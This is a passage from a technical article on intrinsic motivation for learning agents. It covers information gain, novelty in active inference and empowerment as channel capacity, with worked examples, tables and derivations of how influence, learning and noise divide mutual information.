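for any policy and any number of steps. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. The first toss is worth 0.311 bits, the first ten together are worth 0.994, and all the tosses anyone could ever make are worth 1 bit. More generally, an agent with 6 bits of uncertainty about the rules can have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more on at most 600 steps. A changing state has no such limit, because each change can bring new uncertainty.

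The bound does not apply to a bias that could be any number between 0 and 1, since specifying such a number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Sun and colleagues note that the total expected gain then grows like the logarithm of the number of tosses. With a uniform prior, the first thousand tosses yield about 4.4 bits and the first million about 9.4. The total has no upper limit, but each further bit requires quadrupling the number of tosses, so the gain per toss still approaches zero. Sun and colleagues also construct a world in which the gain does not approach zero. Larger gambling machines with more possible outcomes keep becoming available there, so there are always new rules to learn and the reward does not run out.

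These sums hold on average, under the agent's own beliefs, but not necessarily in a single run. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes and tracked an agent's belief about their probabilities. The sum of the one-step divergences rose steadily, as it must. The divergence of the current belief from the original one rose and fell, because some observations pushed the belief back towards its starting point. Information gain therefore behaves like an ordinary reward when an agent plans ahead, but the sum of its past gains does not measure how much it knows.

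Novelty may shrink too fast for an agent that also seeks reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares novelty with the error in an agent's estimate of how good an action is. Over N tries, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and novelty in proportion to 1/N, so going from 100 tries to 10,000 divides the error by 10 and the novelty by 100. An agent that adds novelty to reward at a fixed weight can therefore get poor results from its first tries of the best action and never try it again, because the remaining novelty is too small. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments this happens with a probability that does not shrink over time, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

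Taking the square root of novelty and scaling it suitably fixes the problem, but for a fixed goal the guarantee is no better than that of methods based on visit counts. If someone picks new goals after seeing what the agent has learned, the corrected agent has an advantage over a standard method that explores with one goal in mind. This fits the definition of novelty, which doesn't include a goal.

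### Three simulations

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, isolated curiosity about parameters by putting a simulated rat in a maze of 8 by 8 locations, some of which gave a mild electric shock. The rat always knew where it was, so it had no hidden state to find out, but it did not know which locations gave shocks. Its starting counts for "safe" and "shock" were 1/64 each, and it updated them after each of its 64 moves. It had no preferred location. The rat visited nearly every location with the novelty term, but without that term it made one move, went back to the start and stayed there.

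When the starting counts are small, the rat can learn a lot from a single visit. With starting counts of 1/64, the exact formula gives an expected gain of 0.96 bits for the first visit to a location and 0.08 bits for the second if the first was safe, so the rat has good reason to move on. However, Friston and colleagues used an approximation that works well only for large counts. It gives about 23 bits for the first visit, although the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide at most 1 bit.

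That difference may affect the result. The rat preferred safety to a shock by 2.9 bits, so an unexplored location with even odds of a shock scored about 1.4 bits worse than one it knew to be safe. A rat that looked one move ahead and used the exact gain would stay where it was. The comparison is also a weak test of the novelty term, since the rat without it had no reason to go anywhere. In a later run, the rat had a target in the centre of the maze and made five visits of eight moves each. Within four visits it had learned enough to take the shortest path, and it explored mainly the places it preferred anyway.

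Kouw's 2026 experiment made an agent choose between the two kinds of learning. At a junction, one branch led to a cue that showed which of two goals held the reward, a hidden state that changed at random from trial to trial. The other led to a gate that always sent the agent to the same place, though the agent did not know at first where that was. Each branch took three steps and the agent could not turn back, so it could investigate only one per trial. Its counts for the gate carried over between trials.

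In the first 29 of 200 trials, the agent with Kouw's information constraint always went to the gate. It then had to guess which goal to choose, and guessed right in 34 per cent of these trials. Novelty fell as the agent's error about the gate fell from 0.83 to 0.18. From trial 30 on, the agent always went to the cue and reached the right goal. An agent with ordinary expected free energy, which gives information less weight, last tried the gate on trial 15. It chose the right goal in 95.5 per cent of all trials, compared with 90.5 per cent for the constrained agent.

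Two controls support the explanation that novelty drove the early visits to the gate. An agent that knew from the start where the gate led went straight to the cue, and one whose counts Kouw reset after every trial kept returning to the gate. The agent that already knew where the gate led also chose the right goal on every trial without visiting it, so knowing where it led did not increase reward. Learning this led the curious agents to choose the wrong goal 19 and 9 times.

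Friston and colleagues (2025) added a third kind of gain, about which model as a whole is correct. In their task, an agent faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time and has to name the correct colour. The colour of the centre ball determines where the answer is: red means the left ball, green the centre ball and blue the right ball. The agent knows everything about the game except this rule. It considers 81 candidate rules (3 × 3³), 79 of them distinct, in each of which the colour of one ball indicates which ball to match. It can therefore expect to gain at most log₂ 79 = 6.3 bits about the rule. The agent adopts a candidate once the odds in its favour exceed about nine million to one.

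| Information gains in the score | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 19.4 | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| None (random behaviour) | About half the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

The averages come from 64 games, and the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. In one game, the fully curious agent adopted a wrong rule after six trials. The table does not show how much the gain about models contributes on its own, because the comparison removed it together with the gain about parameters. The only evidence for its separate contribution is a single sequence of trials, in which the full agent found the rule on trial 18 and an agent without that gain was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials. The agents had no preference for correct answers until they adopted a rule, so the experiment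 did not test curiosity against the wish for reward.

A separate term for models gives the agent credit for evidence that its counts miss. The counts treat each combination of colours and choices separately, so a correct answer adds to the count for only one combination, although under the candidate rules it is evidence about many others. An exact calculation of parameter information gain would already include everything the feedback reveals about the rule, because a rule affects the feedback only through the parameters.

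### Agents that only seek knowledge

Some researchers have made parameter information gain an agent's only objective. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent that has a possibly infinite list of environments it might be in and tries to learn as much as possible about which one it is in. Biehl and colleagues show that in their notation this agent maximizes the mutual information between Θ and future observations, given its actions. This is active inference's parameter information gain, with Θ now standing for the whole environment. The related method *VIME* (2016) rewards a learning agent at each step for how far the new observation moves its beliefs about the dynamics.

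An earlier kind of knowledge-seeking agent maximized the entropy of its observations instead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that this works poorly in random environments because noise distracts the agent. In a deterministic environment, H(O|Θ,π) is zero, so maximizing entropy is the same as maximizing information gain. In a noisy environment, subtracting H(O|Θ,π) removes the reward for flipping a coin whose bias the agent already knows.

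Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps. It does so only because being stuck would end its opportunities to learn, and it counts future gains as well as the next one. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that, when planning, an agent should value an action for what the agent learns immediately plus what it could go on to learn from the resulting state. Such an agent keeps its options open while it has something to learn. Once it knows the rules, every action has zero value to it, including actions that lead into a trap.

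## Empowerment as the capacity from actions to future states

A trap costs an agent something even when the agent has nothing left to learn, because nothing it does there makes a difference. Empowerment measures what it loses. For a starting state s,

Emp(s) = max I(A;S′|s)

where the maximum is over all the distributions p(a) from which the agent could draw its action. In n-step empowerment, A is a whole sequence of n actions and S′ is the state after the last one. If every sequence leads to the same future, as in a trap, empowerment is zero.

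The maximum in the formula is the capacity of the channel from actions to future states. A channel turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities, and here the world supplies those probabilities, p(s′|s,a). Shannon proved that the capacity is also the highest rate at which messages can be sent through a channel with as few errors as desired. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of next states the agent can bring about. An agent with 1 bit of empowerment can in effect choose between two next states.

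### What the agent could do

The action information I(A;S′|s) is calculated for one particular distribution over actions, so it depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that always walks north has zero action information because its choice never varies, even though it could have gone elsewhere. Empowerment is the maximum over all action distributions, so it does not depend on the agent's habits.

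Klyubin and colleagues also require the agent to draw its actions from a random source independent of the rest of the world. Without this condition, the mutual information could come from the world's influence on the agent. For example, if someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, their choice provides information about the next hour's weather but has no effect on it. If they decide by tossing a coin, their choice no longer provides that information.

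The distribution that achieves the maximum is "a device for scoring the state" (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*), not a plan for the agent to carry out. The agent then compares the scores of different states and goes where they are high. In the simplest version, used in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), each agent takes the action that gives it the highest empowerment in the next state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as a reward and sums it over the future, discounting later rewards. An agent may then pass through states of low empowerment to reach states where it is higher.

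Ji and colleagues illustrate the two steps with a hiker. A hiker who seeks empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because many trails lead down from it. A hiker who instead maximizes the information their own choices transmit sets off down one of the trails. Ji and colleagues call the first quantity potential empowerment, which is empowerment as defined above, and the second effective empowerment, which is the action information of a particular policy.

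Maximising the information that actions transmit at the next step can require a different policy from maximising it in the long run. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes a world with two states, in which actions have an effect in only one. In that state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to the state without control. Using both actions equally often transmits 1 bit at the next step, which is the one-step empowerment. But the policy that transmits the most information in the long run stays with probability 2/3. This transmits 0.08 bits less at each step in the controllable state, but the agent spends more time there.

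Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four stops and takes them to another. Empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose around the stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. A programmer would mark the same places as subgoals, although the calculation includes no reward for deliveries. Empowerment is higher there because the taxi can do something that it cannot do elsewhere. Since empowerment rewards having this option, a taxi that maximized only empowerment would have a reason to wait beside the passenger but not necessarily to pick them up.

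### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world, the starting state and the action settle the next state, so H(S′|A,s) = 0 and

I(A;S′|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s) = H(S′|s)

This entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally probable, which the agent can achieve by picking one action for each of them and using these actions equally often. If R(s) is the set of reachable states, then

Emp(s) = log₂ |R(s)|

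An agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, the walls block two of the moves, which then have the same result as staying put. Only three outcomes remain, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

| Position | Cells within 1 step | Empowerment (bits) | Cells within 5 steps | Empowerment (bits) |
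|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 61 | 5.93 |
| Beside a long wall | 4 | 2.00 | 36 | 5.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 21 | 4.39 |

Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated empowerment in 2005, using a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the other cells. A five-step calculation therefore captured something about the whole maze. This works only if the world is fairly uniform, because a door six steps away has no effect on five-step empowerment.

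A longer horizon can make empowerment a better guide to action, but it can also make it useless. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — an Introduction*, point out that an agent planning 100 steps ahead could reach every cell of such a maze from every other. Its empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere, so it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere finds no structure in the world.

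### Unreliable actions

When actions can fail, empowerment depends on how reliably they produce their outcomes, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. Suppose a lamp has a switch with two positions, on and off. The lamp matches the switch 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, so both outcomes are possible whatever the agent does. If the agent uses the two positions equally often, the action information is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, the same as the information gain from a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time. Because the two positions are equally reliable, no other mix gives more information, so the empowerment is 0.531 bits.

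The best mix is uneven when some actions are noisier than others. Suppose an agent stands in front of a closed door. If it leaves the door alone, the door stays closed, and if it pushes, the door opens half the time. When the agent pushes with probability 1/2, the door ends up open with probability 1/4, so

I(A;S′|s) = h(0.25) − 0.5 × 1 = 0.311 bits

When it pushes with probability 0.4, the door ends up open with probability 0.2, so

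I(A;S′|s) = h(0.2) − 0.4 × 1 = 0.322 bits

Pushing less often lowers the outcome's entropy by 0.089 bits, but it removes 0.1 bits of noise. This is the best mix, so the door's empowerment is 0.322 bits.

The gap between using all actions equally often and using the best mix of them is small for the door but can be very large. In one example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same outcome and one leads to a different outcome. In another, an agent can fall into a state it cannot leave. Most of its 32 five-step action sequences end in that state, so choosing among all 32 at random gives it almost no influence over where it ends up, even though it could avoid the state by choosing one of the other sequences.

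| Situation | Even use of all actions (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch that works 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Door that opens on half of pushes | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Corner of the grid, one step | 1.371 | 1.585 |
| 100 actions, 99 with the same outcome | 0.081 | 1 |
| Next to an inescapable state, five steps | 0.19 | 1 |

Some programs use even action information as a substitute for empowerment because it is easier to compute. The last two rows show the risk that such a program scores a state by how many redundant or self-destructive actions the agent has there.

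### Calculating the maximum

The standard method for finding the best mix is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts with an even distribution p₁(a) and repeats three steps. In round k, the program first averages over the actions to get the overall distribution of next states:

pₖ(s′|s) = Σₐ pₖ(a) p(s′|s,a)

It then measures how much the result of each action differs from that average:

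dₖ(a) = D(p(s′|s,a)‖pₖ(s′|s))

Finally, it shifts probability towards the actions with more distinctive results:

pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) · 2^dₖ(a) / z

where z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The estimate of empowerment in each round is the average of dₖ(a) over the current mix, which is simply the action information of that mix. For the door, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Probability of pushing | d for leaving alone | d for pushing | Estimate (bits) |
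|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions are equally distinctive, so shifting probability from one to the other gains nothing. The largest d in any round is never below the true capacity, so the program can stop when the estimate is close to the largest d. The starting mix must give every action some probability, because an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

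The algorithm is exact in the limit, but it soon requires too much computation as the sequences get longer. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. In the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. One way to reduce it is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most and build longer ones from where they end. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) instead samples the possible sequences sparsely and considers only deterministic worlds, where counting distinct outcomes is enough.

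Continuous worlds have another difficulty. If the world is deterministic and every action puts a robot arm in a slightly different position, every action has a distinct outcome and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise, so that two outcomes count as different only if they are far enough apart. Shah and colleagues do the same and also treat the world as approximately linear near its present course. For one action and one sensed quantity, their formula reduces to

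Emp(s) ≈ ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

where g is how strongly the action moves the outcome, P limits the average squared size of the action, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With g = 1, P = 3 and σ² = 1, it gives 1 bit. The designer chooses σ², so the absolute number means little in such a world, and only comparisons made with the same noise are informative.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mutual information is symmetric, so a program can also measure influence by how well someone could work out the action from its result. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this to calculate empowerment with neural networks. They started from

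I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s)

The second term requires the true probability of each action given the result, which is hard to calculate. They replaced it with a model r(a|s,s′) that guesses the action from the states before and after:

I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ r(A|s,S′)]

The right side is a lower bound for any r, because the difference between the two sides is the average divergence of the guesses from the true probabilities. In the door example, if the agent uses both actions equally often, an open door means it certainly pushed, and a closed door means there is a 2/3 probability that it left the door alone. Guesses that match these probabilities give the full 0.311 bits. Guesses that are right for the open door but assign probability 1/2 to each action when the door is closed give 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits.

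Training alternates between two steps. The program first trains the guesser on records of what the agent did and where it ended up, which is ordinary supervised learning. It then raises the probability of actions that are easier to guess. With a perfect guesser and no further constraint, these two steps are exactly one round of Blahut–Arimoto. Mohamed and Rezende added a limit on the entropy of the actions to keep the optimization stable.

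The program needs only examples of what happens, not p(s′|s,a) itself. Mohamed and Rezende could therefore estimate empowerment from images, and the resulting behaviour matched that from exact calculation where one was possible. But a poor guesser makes the bound too low, so an agent may avoid a place where it has plenty of influence because the guesser cannot yet interpret the results.

Many later programs use similar bounds to learn a set of skills whose results are easy to tell apart. According to Ji and colleagues, these programs maximize effective empowerment from a fixed starting state. The researchers know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions.

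### Which part of the future counts

Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment using the agent's future observations, while many later authors use the future state. By the data processing inequality, the observation version is never larger than the state version. It is smaller whenever the agent can affect the state in ways it cannot perceive.

A sensor adds to empowerment only if it shows something that the agent can affect. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this by putting a box in the middle of an open grid and calculating five-step empowerment. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell might leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. When the box was fixed in place, it only blocked movement, so empowerment was lower nearby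 whether or not the agent could see the box.

A designer can choose which parts of the future state count. In Shah and colleagues' formula, a matrix selects them, for example including a robot's position but not its speed. Without such a choice, all distinguishable differences between future states count equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong when an assistant maximizes a person's empowerment. The assistant may prefer an interface with thousands of settings nobody cares about to one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have.

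Ji and colleagues found a more favourable result for worlds with finitely many states. If an agent will receive an unknown reward function, and no direction of reward is more likely than another, its empowerment sets a lower limit on how well it can adapt. This guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment but allow almost no adaptation. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable proxy for preparedness only when the differences it measures between future states are roughly the ones that affect reward.

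### Plans that react

In the classical definition of empowerment, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in front of the agent, and the agent can then turn the coin over or leave it. Under any plan fixed before the toss, heads and tails remain equally likely, so the agent's empowerment over the final face is zero, even though it could watch the toss and then make the coin show either face.

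| What counts as the result | Fixed plan (bits) | Plan that reacts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The final face only | 0 | 1 |
| The face after the toss and the final face | 1 | 1 |

The bottom left entry is 1 bit because, as with the coin under the cup, the two faces together reveal the action. To define empowerment over several steps, we must therefore choose separately whether the agent can react along the way and whether the result is the final state or the whole path.

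If the agent can react, ordinary mutual information no longer measures influence. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random, and the agent raises a card of the same colour after each flash. The series of cards and the series of flashes share a lot of information, but all of it flows from the lamp to the agent. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, deals with this by using directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication with feedback. With actions A₁, …, Aₙ and the observations that follow them,

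I(A₁,…,Aₙ → O₁,…,Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term in Massey's directed information measures how much the actions so far improve the prediction of the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. The agent with the cards scores zero because its cards add no information about the next flash. A corresponding measure runs from observations to actions, and the two sum to the mutual information. For fixed plans this second measure is zero, so directed information equals mutual information. Empowerment with feedback is the largest directed information achievable by any policy that reacts to observations.

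Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require much more computation. Feedback makes no difference in a deterministic world, because the agent knows in advance everything it will see. It matters when the agent sees a random event partway through a plan, as with the coin, so it matters more in noisier worlds and over longer horizons.

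Recent work has mostly adopted versions of empowerment with feedback, though the versions differ. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends directed information to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, so it can measure, for example, how much an agent's actions this week could affect its observations next week. The paper also defines plasticity as the information that flows in the opposite direction, from observations to actions, and proves that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment over the agent.

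Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path of states as the outcome. Empowerment defined this way is never smaller than classical empowerment, since it allows more policies and counts the intermediate states as well as the final one. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different possible paths. On the open grid, all 3,125 five-step action sequences trace different paths, which gives 11.61 bits, compared with 5.93 bits for the 61 possible final cells. The extra bits come from different routes to the same cell, and whether they represent control depends on whether the route matters to anyone.

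Ji and colleagues keep a single future state as the result but choose its time at random, with later times less likely. They replace fixed action sequences with skills, which are policies that react to what happens. Empowerment is then the largest mutual information between the choice of skill and the future state. In the coin example, the skills are "make it heads" and "make it tails", which give 1 bit. This version seems closest to the everyday meaning of control, because it counts the futures an agent can choose between, and detours don't increase it.

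### Known states and known dynamics

All these definitions start from a given state, but the agent may not know exactly which state it is in. Capdepuy calculated one-step empowerment for an agent on a line of three squares that can move left, move right or stay. Empowerment is 1 bit at either end and 1.58 bits in the middle. If the agent is at one of the ends and does not know which, every action has two possible results, and its empowerment falls to 0.58 bits even though its body and the line have not changed. In general, average empowerment is lowest when the agent has no information about its starting state, highest when it knows the state exactly, and in between when it has partial knowledge.

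The classical definition makes the stronger assumption that the probabilities p(s′|s,a) are known. In the grid worlds of the early papers, the programmer wrote the rules and supplied them to the calculation. Jung and colleagues were among the first to drop this assumption, by letting the agent learn a model of its surroundings and putting the model's predictions into the same formula. The result is an estimate, and Salge and colleagues warn that the quality of the agent's model can skew it. A separate problem is what happens to empowerment when the agent accounts for its own uncertainty about the dynamics.

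The classical formula treats θ as fixed, so it has no term that could reward learning about θ. Salge and colleagues accept this, writing that empowerment is meant for finding preferred states "once the local dynamics are known", not for exploring. They regard it as a complement to curiosity. If an agent knows little about its environment but has high empowerment, that is "perfectly satisfactory" by this measure. Such an agent has no reason to visit an unfamiliar room unless its model already predicts that it would have more options there.

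## How the two quantities divide the same information

An agent that cannot predict what will happen in an unfamiliar room has something to learn there. For the same reason, it cannot count on controlling anything there, so its estimate of its empowerment is low. To see exactly how learning and control trade off, we have to calculate both from the same predictions, which the notation of Biehl and colleagues lets us do.

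### Scoring a plan and scoring what comes after it

For each sequence of actions that the agent might carry out, its model gives a joint distribution over future observations, hidden states and parameters, based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. Biehl and colleagues call this distribution a complete posterior. In their scheme, an intrinsic motivation is a function that takes the complete posteriors and a sequence of actions, and returns a number. Both of our quantities have this form:

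state information gain = I(S;O|π)

parameter information gain = I(Θ;O|π)

empowerment = max I(A;O′|π)

Here π is the plan under evaluation and O is what the agent will observe while carrying it out. A stands for the actions available to the agent after the plan ends, O′ is the observation that follows them, and the maximum is over distributions of A. If the agent sees the state directly, O′ equals S′.

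Epistemic value scores the actions the agent is choosing now, while empowerment scores the channel from later actions to their outcomes. Suppose a robot in a corridor is considering whether to enter a workshop. Epistemic value measures how much it expects to learn by going in, and empowerment measures how much it could influence what happens next with the moves available inside. A program can compute a plan's epistemic value from predictions for that plan alone, but three-step empowerment for a robot with five actions requires predictions for the plan followed by each of the 125 possible continuations.

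Biehl and colleagues write the state term differently, giving the intrinsic part of expected free energy as −H(O|S,π) + I(Θ;O|π), which is negative ambiguity plus parameter information gain. This leaves out H(O|π), which belongs to the risk term. A designer who deletes the risk term to get an agent without preferences therefore gets one that avoids ambiguity instead of seeking information about the state. If the designer instead makes all K possible observations equally desirable, the risk becomes log₂ K − H(O|π) and the whole score becomes log₂ K − I(S;O|π), so the agent does seek information about the state.

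In the formula for empowerment, the probability of O′ given A is an average over everything the agent is unsure of, including the parameters. This gives empowerment under the agent's beliefs, which may differ from its actual empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, calls these subjective and objective empowerment and observes that they get closer as the agent's beliefs become more accurate.

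### The cue and the switch

Both quantities are expected information gains. Epistemic value is about a hidden cause of what the agent sees, and empowerment is about the agent's own action. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) derive both from the mutual information between an agent's future inputs and another variable in its model. This is information gain when the variable is a state or a parameter, and a form of empowerment when it is the agent's action. This form of empowerment is the action information of the policy the agent follows, not a capacity. Hafner and colleagues also point out that the agent has to infer states and parameters because it never sees them directly, but knows its own action because it selected it.

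In the earlier examples, a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and a switch that works 90 per cent of the time each gave 0.531 bits. Their probability tables describe the same channel, with two inputs, two outputs and an error rate of 0.1. The agent chooses the input to the switch (its position), but it doesn't know and can't choose the input to the cue (the face of the coin).

The numbers match only because the agent considered heads and tails equally likely. If it is already 90 per cent sure of heads, the cue's epistemic value is 0.211 bits. An agent that sets the switch to "on" nine times in ten also has an action information of 0.211 bits, but its empowerment is still 0.531 bits, because it could use the two settings equally often. Epistemic value uses the agent's beliefs as the input distribution, whereas empowerment uses the distribution that maximises the information transmitted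 through the channel. State information gain therefore cannot exceed the sensor's capacity, and it reaches that capacity only if the agent's beliefs match the maximising distribution.

### Influence plus learning

Suppose the agent draws its policy at random from some distribution, and write Π for the policy as a random variable. In the perception-action loop, actions affect observations only through states. Anyone who knows the state can therefore predict the observation equally well with or without knowing the policy, so I(Π;O|S) = 0. The chain rule lets us expand I(Π,S;O) in either order:

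I(S;O) + I(Π;O|S) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

Since the second term is zero,

I(S;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

The left side is the information the observation gives about the state to someone who does not know which policy the agent picked. Part of this information, I(Π;O), is the influence of the policy on the observation, and the agent learns nothing from it because it already knows its policy. The rest, I(S;O|Π), is the agent's state information gain, averaged over the policies it might follow.

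The step I(Π;O|S) = 0 assumes that the agent knows how its sensor works. If it doesn't, applying the same argument to the state and the parameters together gives I(S,Θ;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S,Θ;O|Π). The last term is the agent's full epistemic value, again averaged over policies.

Suppose the agent faces two doors. One leads to a lit room containing a fair coin that has already been tossed, and the other leads to a completely dark room. The agent cannot touch the coin in either case. The state consists of the agent's room and the face of the coin, and the agent will observe heads, tails or darkness.

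If the agent chooses each door with equal probability, it sees darkness half the time and each face a quarter of the time, so H(O) = 1.5 bits. The state determines the observation, so I(S;O) is also 1.5 bits. Of this, 1 bit is influence, because the observation always shows which door the agent took. The other 0.5 bits are learning, the average of 1 bit in the lit room and 0 bits in the dark one.

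| Probability of choosing the lit room | Influence (bits) | Learning (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes only learning always takes the door to the lit room. Influence is greatest when the agent uses both doors equally often, so its empowerment in front of the doors is 1 bit. An agent that maximized the total of learning and influence would take the door to the lit room two-thirds of the time.

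The 1 bit of empowerment is the value of the position where both doors are open, not of choosing either door. If each door locks behind the agent, both rooms have zero empowerment, so an agent that chooses by empowerment is indifferent between seeing the coin and sitting in the dark.

The identity holds for one distribution over policies at a time. But *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) points out that standard empowerment controllers use one distribution to probe a state and another to act. The even choice between the doors may only be a probe, and what the agent learns depends on the door it actually takes.

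### The unfamiliar switch

Uncertainty about the rules divides in a similar way. For one action and the state that follows it, the chain rule gives

I(A,Θ;S′) = I(A;S′) + I(Θ;S′|A)

This is true for any joint distribution, but the terms have their apparent meanings only if the agent chooses its action independently of θ, given what it already knows. If a lamp's switch may be wired normally or in reverse, and an electrician who knows the wiring decides which way to press it, that choice is evidence about the wiring even before the lamp responds. An independent choice provides no such evidence, so I(Θ;S′|A) is all that the agent expects to learn about θ by acting and observing the result. The model of Biehl and colleagues satisfies this condition because the parameters affect imagined future actions only through data that the agent already has.

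Now let the agent press the switch itself. It has two positions and one lamp, and the agent can see both. The agent considers it 80 per cent likely that the wiring is normal, so that "up" turns the lamp on, and 20 per cent likely that the wiring is reversed. The switch never fails. Whichever position the agent chooses, it is 80 per cent sure of the result, so H(S′|A) = h(0.2) = 0.722 bits. If it uses both positions equally often, H(S′) = 1 bit. Then

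I(A;S′) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

I(Θ;S′|A) = 0.722 − 0 = 0.722 bits

One press gives the agent 0.278 bits of influence and 0.722 bits of learning. No other mix of positions gives more influence, so 0.278 bits is also the agent's empowerment under its beliefs. After a single press, the agent knows the wiring, so the next press gives 1 bit of influence and no learning. The switch itself has not changed, and its empowerment calculated from the true wiring was 1 bit from the start.

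Taking the variables in the other order shows what happened to the missing influence:

I(A,Θ;S′) = I(Θ;S′) + I(A;S′|Θ) = 0 + 1

Someone who sees only the lamp learns nothing about the wiring, but someone who knows the wiring can tell from the lamp which position the agent chose. The lamp carries 1 bit in either case. Until it knows the wiring, the agent has to use most of that bit to learn the wiring.

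*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes the same kind of averaging over an unknown state of the world. It calls empowerment calculated from the averaged channel "context-free" and notes that an agent needs to distinguish between states before it can use empowerment to choose its actions. In the example, the unknown state is the wiring. The context-free empowerment is 0.278 bits, but it would be 1 bit with either wiring if the agent knew which wiring the switch had.

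If the switch can also fail, some of the uncertainty remains even after the agent knows the wiring. The variety of possible results then has three parts:

H(S′) = I(A;S′) + I(Θ;S′|A) + H(S′|A,Θ)

The three parts are influence, learning about the rules, and noise. The table divides 1 bit this way for several switches, assuming the agent uses both positions equally often.

| Switch | Influence (bits) | Learning about the wiring (bits) | Noise (bits) |
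|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring equally likely to be normal or reversed, never fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wiring 80% likely to be normal, never fails | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Wiring 80% likely to be normal, fails 10% of the time | 0.173 | 0.358 | 0.469 |
| Wiring known, fails 20% of the time | 0.278 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Wiring known, never fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that is unsure how a perfectly reliable switch works has 0.278 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent that fully understands a noisy one. Ignorance and noise both lower empowerment when it is computed under the agent's beliefs, but pressing the switch can remove only the ignorance, and one press is enough. Parameter information gain is therefore positive for the first agent and zero for the second.

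Hafner and colleagues allow an agent to combine several variables in one objective. An agent that combined its action and the wiring would maximize I(A,Θ;S′). For a switch that never fails, this is 1 bit whatever the agent believes about the wiring, so the agent would have no preference between a switch it understands and one it doesn't.

### Opposite signs

The conflict is sharpest when the agent sees every state directly. Furutanpey and Dustdar noted that the state information gain from an action is then the entropy of the state that the agent predicts. Averaging over actions gives H(S′|A), so

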